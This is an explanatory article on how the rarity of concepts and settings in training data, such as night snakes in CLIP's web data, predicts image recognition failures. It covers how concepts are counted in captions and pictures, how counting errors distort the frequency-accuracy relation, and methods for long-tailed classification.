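# How the frequency of concepts and settings in training data predicts image recognition failures

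## How image recognisers learn, and why their training data are uneven

Image recognition is the task of naming what a picture shows. To build a model that does this, people gather pictures, each with a label or a caption, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its answers mostly agree with them. A *concept* is a kind of thing that the model has to recognise, usually named by a noun, such as "dog" or "night snake". *Concept frequency* is the number of training examples in which a concept appears, counted by a stated method. These frequencies differ enormously, and models tend to fail on rare concepts. They also tend to fail on common things in uncommon settings, such as a fish in open water when most training pictures show it in an angler's hands.

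In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2021 for matching pictures with text. CLIP models reached 60 to 80% overall on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of objects and animals, but scored below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake, a small North American species. The night snake is also among the ImageNet classes that appear least often in captions from large public web datasets. These results alone do not establish whether scarcity caused the failure or, if it did, how many more examples the models would have needed.

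Mislabelled test images are partly to blame for the low score. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked ecologists to check ImageNet's wildlife pictures, and the ecologists judged that 82% of the "night snake" test images showed something else. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so only about nine show night snakes, and a model that named every animal correctly would score 18%. A model that scored below 10% got at most four images right, so it still missed at least five of the nine night snakes, but this is a much smaller failure than the raw score suggests.

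### Learning from labels and learning from captions

In *supervised training*, people fix a list of classes in advance and label each training picture with one of them. The network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*, and a final layer turns the embedding into one score per class. A standard formula, the *softmax*, converts the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If the label is "fox" and the network gives "fox" a probability p, the penalty for that picture is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The training procedure then changes every adjustable number in the network slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this with the next batch of pictures.

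A supervised classifier can only assign labels from a fixed list, and someone has to label every training picture. The advantage is that the people who build the dataset control its make-up. ImageNet has 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, which its makers intended to be balanced.

CLIP learns from pictures paired with text instead of from a fixed list of categories. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. They trained two networks together, one that turns pictures into embeddings and one that turns text into embeddings of the same length, so that the two kinds can be compared. Cosine similarity measures how alike two embeddings are, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

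The model is trained to match each picture with its caption. In a batch of three pairs, comparing every picture with every caption gives a three-by-three table of similarities, with three entries for true pairs and six for false ones. For each picture, a softmax across the three captions gives a probability p for the true one, and the penalty is again −log p. The same calculation is done for each caption across the three pictures, and the loss is the average of the two. Lowering the loss makes true pairs more similar and false pairs less similar, which is why the method is called *contrastive training*. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each table had just over a billion entries.

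A model trained this way can sort pictures into classes that nobody specified beforehand, which is called *zero-shot classification*. The user writes one sentence per class, typically "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and the model picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Suppose the picture shows a night snake on gravel and there are three candidate captions. The similarities below are invented. The last column shows the softmax of the similarities after they are multiplied by 100, the largest scaling factor that Radford and colleagues allowed.

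| Candidate caption | Similarity to the picture | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a night snake | 0.27 | 27% |
| A photo of a garter snake | 0.28 | 73% |
| A photo of a rope | 0.19 | under 0.1% |

The model outputs the wrong label, "garter snake", by a margin of 0.01. It clearly distinguishes snakes from ropes, but its text embedding for "night snake" is not close enough to its embeddings of night snake pictures. Both kinds of embedding were learned from whatever pairs of night snake pictures and text were in the training data.

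The wording of the captions also affects accuracy. Adding "A photo of a" before the class name raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, probably because web captions are seldom a single word, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5 points. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's labelled training pictures, matching ResNet-50, a well-known supervised network trained on all of them. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, still describes the same pair of encoders, matching within a batch and prompt templates.

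The term "zero-shot" is slightly misleading. It means that the model had no labelled examples of the task, but its training data may still have included night snakes. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) attribute much of CLIP's success to the presence of the tested concepts in its training data. The number of night snakes in a web collection depends on how many people have photographed one, put the picture online and written the right name beside it.

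### Head, tail and Zipf's law

When a dataset's concepts are listed from most to least frequent, the few with very many examples form the *head*, and the many with few examples form the *tail*. There is no natural boundary between the two, so researchers choose their own. Parashar and colleagues, for example, define the tail as the rarest 20% of a test's classes.

Object labels show the same pattern as captions. For *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) had annotators mark whatever objects they could find in pictures that had been collected without a list of categories in mind. *MosaicFusion* (2023), which uses the resulting dataset, reports that in a training set of 100,000 images, 405 categories appear in more than 100 images, 461 in 11 to 100, and 337 in ten or fewer. More than a quarter of the categories therefore have at most ten training images. The natural imbalance is greater,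 because Gupta and colleagues deliberately reduced the share of the most frequent categories. In COCO, the older dataset from which they took their pictures, the category "person" alone accounts for 30%. Labelling more images does not eliminate rare categories because, as they point out, it mostly turns up new ones.

Gupta and colleagues call this distribution Zipfian, after a regularity that the linguist George Kingsley Zipf described in the frequencies of words. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf’s law*, states it as follows:

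frequency of the word at rank i = C / i

C is a constant that depends on the text. The second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth most common occurs 1/100 as often.

The formula gives very uneven collections when applied to pictures. In a collection of a million pictures, each showing one of 1,000 concepts, with shares proportional to 1/rank, the most frequent concept has about 134,000 pictures and the least frequent has 134. The top ten concepts make up 39% of the collection, while the bottom 500 make up 9%. Doubling the collection adds another 134,000 pictures of the most frequent concept and 134 of the least frequent.

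Real data follow Zipf's law only roughly, even in text, where the law originated. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 English texts, and one version fitted a little over 40% of them by a strict statistical test. For image data, it is safest to use the law to describe the general shape of the distribution, with a steep head and a very long tail, and not to calculate exact shares.

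The same uneven distribution appears in every large web collection that researchers have examined. Udandarao and colleagues traced some 4,000 concepts through several image-text datasets and found that over two-thirds occur with almost negligible frequency relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tend to be rare in all of them. Concept frequencies were correlated at 0.63 to 0.97 between four datasets that ranged from 3 million to 400 million pairs and were built in quite different ways. Switching to another web dataset is therefore unlikely to supply the missing images of a rare concept such as the night snake.

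In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance without relying on captions. They sorted DataComp, a large public collection, into 50,000 clusters of similar-looking images. The average cluster held about 12,000 images, but some held more than a million and others fewer than 1,000.

OpenAI tried to even out CLIP's data while collecting it. Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs using 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. The cap limited the number of pairs for common terms but could not add pairs for rare ones. The collection would have held up to 10 billion pairs if every search had reached the cap, but it held 400 million, or roughly 800 per search. Parashar and colleagues examined the published statistics of MetaCLIP, a later model whose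 makers used the same cap, and found that more than half of the searches, including the one for "tailed frog", had returned fewer than 50 pairs.

### What an average leaves out

Most published scores are averages, and an average can stay high while a model fails completely on some rare classes. For example, a hypothetical test could have 1,000 pictures, with three classes appearing about as often as they would in someone's photo collection.

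| Class | Test pictures | Correct | Accuracy on the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Fox | 90 | 63 | 70% |
| Night snake | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 919 | 91.9% |

Overall accuracy is 91.9%, close to the figure for dogs, because nine in ten pictures are of dogs. *Per-class accuracy* is the fraction of a class's pictures that are classified correctly. Its mean over the three classes, which gives the night snake as much weight as the dog, is 58.3%.

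ImageNet has the same number of test pictures in every class, so overall accuracy equals the average of the per-class accuracies. That average can still hide failures because each of the thousand classes contributes only a thousandth of the score. Raising ten classes from zero to perfect would add one percentage point. In *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023) found that a CLIP model with 64.1% overall accuracy scored exactly 0% on ten classes. To measure such failures, they averaged accuracy over only the k worst classes. The average for the worst hundred was 14.7%, which implies about 69.5% for the other nine hundred.

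Overall accuracy can rise while accuracy on the worst classes falls. Replacing the single template "A photo of a" with an ensemble of templates raised the same model's overall accuracy from 66.8% to 68.2%, but lowered accuracy on its ten worst classes from 3.2% to 1.2%.

Shao and colleagues did not count training examples, so their list of failing classes does not show whether those classes are rare. Some of the zeros may also come from bad labels, since Luccioni and Rolnick found 16 wildlife classes in which at least half the test images were mislabelled. Parashar and colleagues compared frequency and accuracy more directly. They found that a CLIP-style model trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned web pictures, was 64.8% accurate on the more frequent 80% of ImageNet classes and 55.2% accurate on the rarest 20%. Its overall accuracy was 62.9%, less than two points below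 its accuracy on the frequent classes, even though it did almost ten points worse on the rare ones.

Mislabelling probably also explains some of that gap, because images of rare animals are prone to wrong labels. Of the 50 test images for the black-footed ferret, an endangered species, 48 were mislabelled, and nearly all of those showed pet ferrets indoors.

A test with cleaner labels shows a wider gap. To build the test, named "Let It Wag!", Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 pictures of the 290 concepts that were scarcest across their datasets, including the wormsnake and eggnog, and checked the labels by hand. Liang and colleagues' best model in one 2026 comparison scored 69.2% on ImageNet and 46.5% on "Let It Wag!", even though choosing among 290 names should be easier than choosing among 1,000. But the two tests cover different concepts, and many of the rare ones may be hard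 to tell apart however often they appear in training data.

### Classes, pictures and subpopulations

Per-class accuracy shows which classes fail, but not which pictures within a class fail. Within a class, the setting matters, including the background, the place, the viewpoint and whatever else is in the frame. Luccioni and Rolnick found people, often anglers holding up their catch, in 61.6% of the pictures in five ImageNet fish classes, including the tench and the sturgeon. A classifier can therefore train on many pictures of tench but very few of tench swimming. If it then fails on an underwater photograph of a tench, the cause may be how rarely tench appear without people in the training data, rather than how often they appear overall.

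Failures can also concentrate in a *subpopulation*, or group, which is a part of the data that shares a class, an attribute such as background, or both. In ImageNet's "jay" class, 62% of the pictures show the blue jay, which is one of 49 species of jay and lives only in the United States and Canada. If the classifier is used on wild birds in Europe, where there are no blue jays, the shares of the groups within the class change, and accuracy measured mostly on blue jays is a poor guide to how well it will do. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subpopulation where the model does worst.

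Frequency can be counted at each of these levels: the number of training pictures that show a night snake, the number that show a tench and no person, and the number of jays that are Eurasian jays. The difficulty of counting depends on what people have already recorded about the pictures. ImageNet labels jays only as "jay", so Luccioni and Rolnick needed bird experts to go back through the images and name the species. A web collection of 400 million captioned pictures has no class labels.

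## Counting how often a concept appears in training data

Without class labels, researchers estimate concept frequency in a web collection by searching the texts, the pictures or both. For a concept c, let T(c) be the set of picture-text pairs whose text mentions c, and I(c) the set of pairs whose picture shows it. Three counts follow:

text count = |T(c)|

image count = |I(c)|

matched count = |T(c) ∩ I(c)|

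The vertical bars stand for the number of pairs in a set, and ∩ for the pairs that two sets share. The matched count is never larger than either of the other two counts and can be much smaller than both. Of the three, it comes closest to the number of pairs that contrastive training can use to link a name to an appearance. A night snake picture captioned "our camping trip" may help shape the picture embeddings, but it does not connect the animal with the words "night snake".

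### Searching the captions

Parashar and colleagues estimated how often each concept appears by counting the captions that mention it, partly to save storage. The captions of LAION-400M take up about 60 gigabytes, while the whole dataset takes up about 10 terabytes. They first asked ChatGPT for common names for each concept, because people use many names for the same thing. For example, a caption may call a tiger "Panthera tigris", and LAION captions mention an "ATM" ten times as often as a "cash machine", the name that ImageNet uses. They then used a plain string search to find every caption containing any of these names. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the search took five hours and returned 400 million captions from LAION-2B, a larger collection of about two billion image-caption pairs.

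Some of those captions use the word in another sense. A search for "tiger" also finds captions about tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods. Parashar and colleagues therefore gave Llama-2, an open language model, each caption and a definition of the concept, and asked whether the caption used the word in that sense. They counted only the captions that Llama-2 classified as matching the definition.

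A concept's count depends on how the concept is defined. "Samoyed" is a dog breed in ImageNet but also the name of a people in Siberia, and the published list of definitions the researchers used had entries for both. To choose between definitions, they downloaded 32 image-caption pairs per concept and checked the filter's output by hand. They adjusted the definition until *precision*, the share of retained captions that refer to the concept, passed 85%.

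That is a fairly weak guarantee for any single concept. Passing 85% on 32 pairs takes at least 28 correct, and 28 is statistically compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The figure is also somewhat inflated because the same 32 pairs were used to choose the definition. It doesn't measure *recall*, the share of all relevant captions that the search finds. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure precision or recall for the whole collection without correct labels.

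### Checking the captions against the pictures

Udandarao and colleagues counted how often concepts appear in both the texts and the pictures in training data. They took the concepts from 27 test datasets, using class names from 17 classification tests and nouns from the captions or prompts of ten image search and image generation tests. After they dropped concepts with fewer than five test examples, 4,029 remained, including activities such as "brushing teeth" and places such as "abbey".

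The researchers built an index of the captions. They used the language tool spaCy to pick out the nouns in each caption and reduce words to their dictionary forms, or *lemmas*, so that "snakes" became "snake". The index listed the captions that contained each lemma. For a name of several words, they looked up each word separately and kept the captions that contained all of them, even if the words were not next to each other. For example, "Snake crossing the road at night" would count as a caption match for "night snake".

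To count concepts in the pictures, Udandarao and colleagues used RAM++, a tagging model that Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Set Image Tagging with Multi-Grained Text Supervision*, trained to list everything a picture shows. Given a picture and a list of described concepts, RAM++ outputs a probability for each concept. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions. The one for "tench" mentions a greenish or brownish body and reddish fins. Udandarao and colleagues counted a concept as present if its probability reached 0.7. They also tried 0.5 and 0.6, but chose the strictest threshold because it let in fewer pictures that didn't show the concept, though it missed more that did. Their main measure is the matched count, the number of pairs in which both the index and RAM++ detect the concept.

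The two pipelines can produce different counts even if every tool works as intended. Here are five invented pairs and the methods that would count each one toward "tiger".

| Picture | Caption | Captions, with synonyms and sense filter | Caption words | Image tag | Caption words and image tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Tiger on a rock | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tiger | Panthera tigris, adult male | yes | no | yes | no |
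| Shark | Tiger shark near a reef | no | yes | no | no |
| Tiger | Our trip to India | no | no | yes | no |
| Closed gate | The tiger enclosure | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Count** | | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The first three methods give the same total but select different pairs. The matched count is the strictest, and it misses the second pair even though that pair includes a correct name for the animal.

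### How often captions and pictures disagree

Udandarao and colleagues also measured how many pairs have a picture and caption that share no counted concept, which they call misaligned pairs. To check the results, they judged whether the caption was irrelevant to the picture in 200 random pairs from each dataset.

| Dataset | Pairs with no shared concept | Irrelevant captions in the hand check |
|---|---|---|
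| CC-3M | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CC-12M | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |

The number in each dataset's name is its approximate size in millions of pairs. YFCC-15M comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where people often describe the occasion instead of what the picture shows, and nobody filtered its texts for quality. The makers of LAION-400M used a CLIP model to discard pairs whose text and picture did not match. The hand check supports the overall rates, but it does not show that the software flagged the right pairs.

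An image and its caption count as aligned if they share a single concept, so captions can omit most of what is in the pictures even when the misalignment rate is low. For example, a picture of a man, a dog and a bicycle with the caption "man" counts as aligned, but the text counts for "dog" and "bicycle" don't include it.

Captions often leave out objects that appear in the images, as a newer dataset shows. For *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) used software to label the objects in 128 million image-text pairs from DataComp. According to the paper's supplement, the captions in a sample of a million pairs contained the exact names of the labelled concepts only 3.9% of the time, even after translation into English. Accepting plurals, synonyms and similar spellings raised this to between 9.8% and 32.7%, depending on how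 loose a match counted. Some of the shortfall must come from wrong labels, and this pool had not been filtered the way LAION-400M was. Even so, a text count probably misses most appearances of everyday objects, which people rarely name.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) counted people without using captions, by running an object detector over every picture they could still download. The detector found 200 million people large enough to classify, in 107.5 million pictures, or about 29% of the total. In a hand check of 200 pictures, its output was fully correct for 82.5%. It had marked something that was not a person in 10% and missed someone in 7.5%. People are among the easiest things to detect, so counts for rarer concepts are likely to be less accurate.

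LAION and DataComp distribute web addresses rather than the pictures themselves, and pictures disappear from the web over time. Girrbach and colleagues had 90.7% of LAION-400M in a copy from September 2022, while Ghosh and colleagues could fetch only 79% of one DataComp pool by September 2024. An image count made today therefore describes somewhat different data from what the older models trained on.

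Caption counting remains common because it takes little computation. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) treats each lemma in the LAION-400M captions as a concept. To reduce noise, it keeps only the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times, which excludes rarer words. *Mapping the Concept Landscape* (2026) describes a method that turns each caption into a graph, with concepts as points and grammatical or other links between them, again using spaCy and only the text. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) keeps the stricter rule that the caption and RAM++ must agree, and applies it to 945 nouns and their combinations.

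### Models with undisclosed training data

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can count the concepts in it. Parashar and colleagues instead compared CLIP's accuracy with concept frequencies in LAION. Udandarao and colleagues argue that this substitution is justified because concept frequencies are correlated across web datasets. The correlations were 0.79 to 0.97 among the three smaller datasets in the table above, but only 0.63 to 0.76 between those three and LAION-400M.

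The lower range is the better guide for CLIP because it comes from comparing a very large collection with others assembled differently. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit to another dataset's frequencies accounts for 40 to 58% of the variation in LAION-400M's frequencies. That is enough to tell most head concepts from most tail concepts, but not to estimate a single concept's count reliably.

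The substitution is less certain than the correlations suggest, for two reasons. Udandarao and colleagues used the same index and the same tagger on all four datasets, so a concept that the tagger regularly misses will look rare in all of them, which raises the correlation. Also, none of the four datasets used OpenAI's cap, which should make the most common concepts less dominant. However, the cap applied to search terms rather than concepts. Parashar and colleagues found that "sneaker" and "running shoes" were separate searches in the MetaCLIP data, so the same kind of shoe could fill two quotas. They also found that a search for "keyboard" brought in many pictures of computer mice. Even less is public about the data behind commercial assistants, so some researchers instead use how often a word appears in books.

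### Ambiguous names, copies and lookalikes

Ambiguous and broad names inflate the counts of the most frequent concepts. Among concepts with more than 10,000 matches in CC-3M and CC-12M, Udandarao and colleagues found many words with several meanings, such as "watch", "fly" and "bear", as well as broad terms such as "dog", which covers dozens of ImageNet classes for particular breeds. A photo of a Yorkshire terrier captioned "my dog" adds to the count for "dog", but not to the count for "Yorkshire terrier" if the index requires the breed's name.

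Some class names are unlikely to appear in captions. Parashar and colleagues found at most one LAION picture each for "annual crop" and "herbaceous vegetation", two classes in a test of satellite images. They attribute this to a shortage of satellite pictures. That is plausible, but few people would caption a satellite picture with these phrases even if they posted one. A text count cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

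Repeated pictures also inflate the counts. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, compared compressed CLIP embeddings and found that roughly 700 million of the two billion pictures were duplicates or near-duplicates of others. Using the uncompressed embeddings as the standard, they estimated that 91% of the flagged pictures were true duplicates. One picture appeared more than 5,000 times. Duplicates are even more common among captions, making up 54% of those in the English part of the collection, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). A concept with 5,000 matches could therefore have 5,000 different photographs or one product picture reused on thousands of web pages. A model surely learns less about how the object can look from the second case, but both pipelines count the two cases equally.

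The hardest errors to remove involve closely related species. In their supplement, Ghosh and colleagues ran RAM++ with a list of 19,261 concepts, almost five times as long as the earlier one. At the 0.7 threshold, it tagged a single photograph of a snake with more than 30 kinds of snake, including the black mamba, the puff adder and the Burmese python. Raising the threshold to 0.8 still left 17 kinds. A picture of a fisherman with his catch produced a similar list of fish.

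Requiring a caption match does not help much here. If the tagger accepts nearly any snake as a night snake, the matched count for "night snake" is close to the text count. A picture of another snake could pass both checks if its caption read "Snake crossing the road at night" or if its uploader mistakenly called it a night snake. Even ImageNet's labels contain many such species errors.

To remove such false tags, Ghosh and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.75 and passed the remaining tags to GroundingDINO, a detector that locates a named object and draws a box around it. They ran the detector at four image sizes and merged the overlapping boxes. Of the 19,261 concepts, 12,253 had at least one box in the 128 million pictures. The median one of these had 489 boxes, while "man" had 21 million. Each box counts one object, so a picture of three men adds three. Ghosh and colleagues say their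 strict procedure under-represents extremely rare concepts. Some of the 7,008 concepts without boxes are probably in the pictures, but the detector failed to find them.

Models' accuracy on concepts with a count of zero also suggests that many of these counts are wrong. Udandarao and colleagues left these concepts out of their main analysis because the counts are noisy, but reported the accuracy separately. Three models trained on LAION-400M averaged between 47% and 60% on concepts with no matches, about the same as on concepts with one to ten matches. The models may have recognised some of these concepts from related ones, or from parts of the names, but it is hard to see how they could do so well if the pictures and names were really absent. Zero counts were more informative for models trained on the much smaller CC-3M, whose accuracy was 4 to 5% on concepts with no matches and 12 to 14%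 on those with one to ten.

### Errors that weaken a relation and errors that create one

Researchers use these counts to test whether models do better on more frequent concepts, usually by plotting accuracy against the logarithm of the count. Different kinds of counting error affect the plot differently.

If the tagger misses half the pictures of every concept, every count is halved. On a logarithmic scale, this moves all the points the same distance to the left. The slope, which shows how much accuracy rises for each tenfold increase in frequency, would still be correct, but the plot would understate the number of pictures corresponding to a given accuracy.

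Errors that vary at random from concept to concept make the slope look too small. If they are unrelated to both true frequency and accuracy, the standard formula is

measured slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true log frequencies across concepts and E is the variance of the errors, also in logarithms. Suppose that true frequencies have a standard deviation of one factor of ten, and that counts are typically off by a factor of about three, or half a factor of ten. Then V is 1, E is 0.25, and a true gain of 10 points per tenfold increase shows up as 8. Ambiguous names, repeated pictures and the use of LAION as a substitute for CLIP's data probably have mostly this effect, so correcting them should make the relation stronger.

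Tagging errors can create a false relation between frequency and accuracy if whatever causes them also makes the model under test less accurate. For example, suppose two concepts have 10,000 pictures each, but one is easy to recognise and the other is hard, so the tagger finds 8,000 pictures of the first and 800 of the second. If CLIP scores 70% on the first and 60% on the second, accuracy appears to rise by 10 points for a tenfold increase in frequency, although the true frequencies are equal.

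This is a real possibility with RAM++, because it overlaps with the models and datasets in the analysis. Huang and colleagues trained it on data that included CC-3M and CC-12M, and it uses CLIP's text encoder. It also performs worse on uncommon tags. Huang and colleagues measured this with *mean average precision*, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a tagger ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that do not. On ImageNet pictures, RAM++ scored 72.4 for 492 common tags and 55.0 for 508 uncommon ones.

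CLIP's scores on the same test make this less worrying. With hand-written prompts, CLIP scored 56.6 on the common ImageNet tags and 58.6 on the uncommon ones. The tags that RAM++ handles badly were therefore no harder for CLIP, and undercounting them would weaken the relation between frequency and accuracy on ImageNet. On OpenImages, another labelled collection, both models did worse on the uncommon tags. RAM++ fell from 86.6 to 75.4 and CLIP from 73.6 to 66.2, so RAM++'s errors could contribute to a relation there.

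Udandarao and colleagues repeated their analysis using only text counts, which do not involve the RAM++ tagger, and accuracy still rose with frequency. The tagger's errors therefore cannot fully explain the relationship. Text counts can also mislead, however, because an awkward class name such as "herbaceous vegetation" is both rare in captions and a poor prompt for zero-shot classification. A model could fail on such a class even if its training data held thousands of suitable pictures under another name.

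## Why a classifier errs on classes with few training examples

Researchers can avoid these counting problems by setting the number of training pictures themselves. For *The Devil is in the Tails*, Van Horn and Perona (2017) used photographs from eBird, a website where birdwatchers record their sightings. They *fine-tuned* Inception-v3, a network already trained on ImageNet, by continuing its training on the bird pictures. Their datasets covered 10, 100 or 1,000 species, with between 10 and 10,000 training pictures of each. They tested each model on 30 new pictures per species. The smaller datasets were subsets of the larger ones, so a species kept the same test pictures however many training pictures it had. Differences in accuracy along a row of this table therefore come from the number of training pictures, not from the choice of species.

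| Number of species | 10 pictures each | 100 pictures each | 1,000 pictures each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.6% | 74.0% | 88.6% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 70.2% | 87.3% |
| 1,000 | 33.2% | 71.5% | too few photographs |

The ten-species model reached 96% accuracy when trained on 10,000 pictures of each species. Van Horn and Perona concluded that each tenfold increase in data at least halved the error. The one exception in these results is the ten-species model's step from 10 to 100 pictures per species, where the error fell from 44.4% to 26.0%. Once there were 100 pictures of each species, the number of species mattered much less than the number of pictures.

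### What the tail gains from the head

To make the data uneven, Van Horn and Perona then divided 1,000 species into a small head and a large tail. They kept ten pictures of each tail species and added pictures of the head species.

| Head species | Pictures per head species | Head accuracy | Tail accuracy | Tail accuracy, choosing only among tail species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 24.7% | 33.2% | 33.4% |
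| 10 | 1,000 | 89.3% | 34.2% | 36.4% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 94.7% | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 25.8% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 86.1% | 38.6% | 50.9% |

Adding almost 100,000 training pictures of ten well-represented species raised accuracy on species with few pictures by only 1.6 percentage points. From results like this, Van Horn and Perona concluded that the network transferred almost nothing from the well-represented species to the others.

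The last column, which comes from their supplement, suggests a different explanation. To calculate it, they ignored the head species' scores, so the model could choose only among tail species. With 1,000 training pictures of each of 100 head species, this restriction raised tail accuracy from 38.6% to 50.9%. So for 12.3% of the tail pictures, the correct species scored highest among the tail species, but a head species scored higher still. When every species had ten training pictures, this happened for only 1% of tail pictures. The extra head pictures improved the embeddings of tail species, but they also made the model choose head species more often.

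The same thing happened in four datasets that Van Horn and Perona modelled on eBird's actual distribution. For each, they trained one model on all the species and another on only the tail species. When both models chose only among tail species, the one that had also trained on head species was 0.4 to 7.5 points more accurate. Letting it choose head species as well lowered its accuracy on tail pictures by 1.8 to 8.2 points, which was more than the gain in all four datasets.

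Drawing training pictures equally from all species, instead of in proportion to their numbers, did not improve accuracy on tail species. With 100 head species, tail accuracy was 33.5% under equal sampling and 38.6% under ordinary sampling. If head species have 1,000 pictures and tail species have ten, equal sampling uses each tail picture 100 times as often as each head picture. Repeating the same ten pictures adds no new views of the bird, and the network may have fitted those ten more closely.

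### Bias towards frequent classes

A classifier can have good embeddings and still choose frequent classes too often, because of its final layer. That layer holds one list of numbers, or *weight vector*, for each class. Leaving aside a small constant, the score for class j is

score = length of weight vector j × length of the picture's embedding × cosine similarity between them

The embedding's length is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest, but the weight vector's length does. Suppose a picture of a night snake has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the "night snake" weight vector and 0.6 with the "garter snake" one. If the garter snake's vector is 1.5 times as long, its relative score is 0.9 against the night snake's 0.8, and the classifier chooses "garter snake" even though the embedding points more towards "night snake". In zero-shot classification, CLIP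 compares embeddings by cosine similarity alone, so length cannot bias it this way.

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found that classes with more training pictures have longer weight vectors. They used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet reduced so that each class has between five and 1,280 training pictures. After ordinary training, they froze everything except the network's final layer and retrained that layer, sampling every class equally often. The test set had the same number of pictures for every class.

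| Training method | Classes with over 100 pictures | 20 to 100 pictures | Under 20 pictures | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary sampling | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Whole network, equal sampling | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Ordinary sampling, then final layer retrained with equal sampling | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

Accuracy on the rarest classes more than tripled without new pictures or changes to the embeddings. Equal sampling throughout training helped much less, because ordinary sampling produced the best embeddings and equal sampling was useful only for the final layer. This fits the disappointing result of Van Horn and Perona, who had used equal sampling for the whole network.

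Kang and colleagues also corrected the bias without retraining. They divided each weight vector by its length raised to a power τ between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 the vectors don't change, and at τ = 1 they all have the same length. Raising τ increases accuracy on rare classes but lowers it on frequent ones.

Some of this bias is appropriate if the model will be used on data with the same class shares as the training data. Suppose one species has 100 times as many pictures as another, and a blurred photograph looks 20 times more typical of the rare one. By Bayes' rule, the odds are still 5 to 1 in favour of the common species. A classifier that chose the common species would usually be right in a collection with those shares, but would do badly on a test with 30 pictures of each. How much of the bias to remove therefore depends on where the model will be used and how serious it is to miss a rare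 class.

Correcting the final layer does not always make rare classes as easy as common ones. In the experiment on ImageNet-LT, the accuracy gap between the most frequent and the rarest classes shrank from 58.2 to 34.5 points. The remaining gap may exist because the network embeds rare classes poorly, or because it is hard to place a boundary around a class with only a few examples. On iNaturalist 2018, a naturally uneven collection covering 8,142 species, the gap nearly disappeared. One network with rescaled weight vectors scored about 69% on each of the frequent, intermediate and rare groups of species. Perhaps related species are so similar that a network can learn most of what it needs to recognize a rare one from its relatives.

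Later work has mostly accepted that embeddings learned from head classes also work for tail classes. *Rectifying Soft-Label Entangled Bias in Long-Tailed Dataset Distillation* (2025) cites the success of retrained final layers as evidence that a network trained on uneven data still captures enough about rare classes. *SimLTD* (2024) applies the idea to object detection. It trains a detector on head classes, freezes most of the network, and then adapts it to tail classes by changing only the parts that name objects and draw boxes around them.

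Other methods try to transfer more than embeddings. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes several that use the variation within head classes to estimate how much a rare class should vary, and one that pastes rare objects onto backgrounds from pictures of head classes. These methods may not be worth the effort, since *LTRL* (2024) reports that randomly distorting the training pictures, a general technique, worked better than methods designed to transfer knowledge to rare classes.

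### Rare animals on unfamiliar cameras

As of 2026, classifiers still fail severely on rare classes, even with methods designed for them. In *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, Liu and Burghardt (2026) trained a network on North American Camera Trap Images (NACTI), a dataset of 3.7 million pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. More than half of the pictures show domestic cows. Liu and Burghardt kept at most 100,000 pictures per class, which left about 816,000 in 48 classes.

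Their best model used LDAM, a training method that deliberately makes the task harder for rare classes. During training, it subtracts a margin from the correct class's score, so that class has to outscore the others by more than a tiny amount. The margin is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of training pictures in the class, so a class with ten pictures gets a margin ten times as large as a class with 100,000.

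The model scored 99.40% on held-out NACTI pictures and 99.22% on the tail classes. These figures are much too optimistic. Camera traps shoot in bursts, and the random split could put one frame of a burst in the training set and a nearly identical one in the test set. On ENA, a separate collection of camera-trap pictures, the same model scored 52.55% on nine species, all from NACTI's tail.

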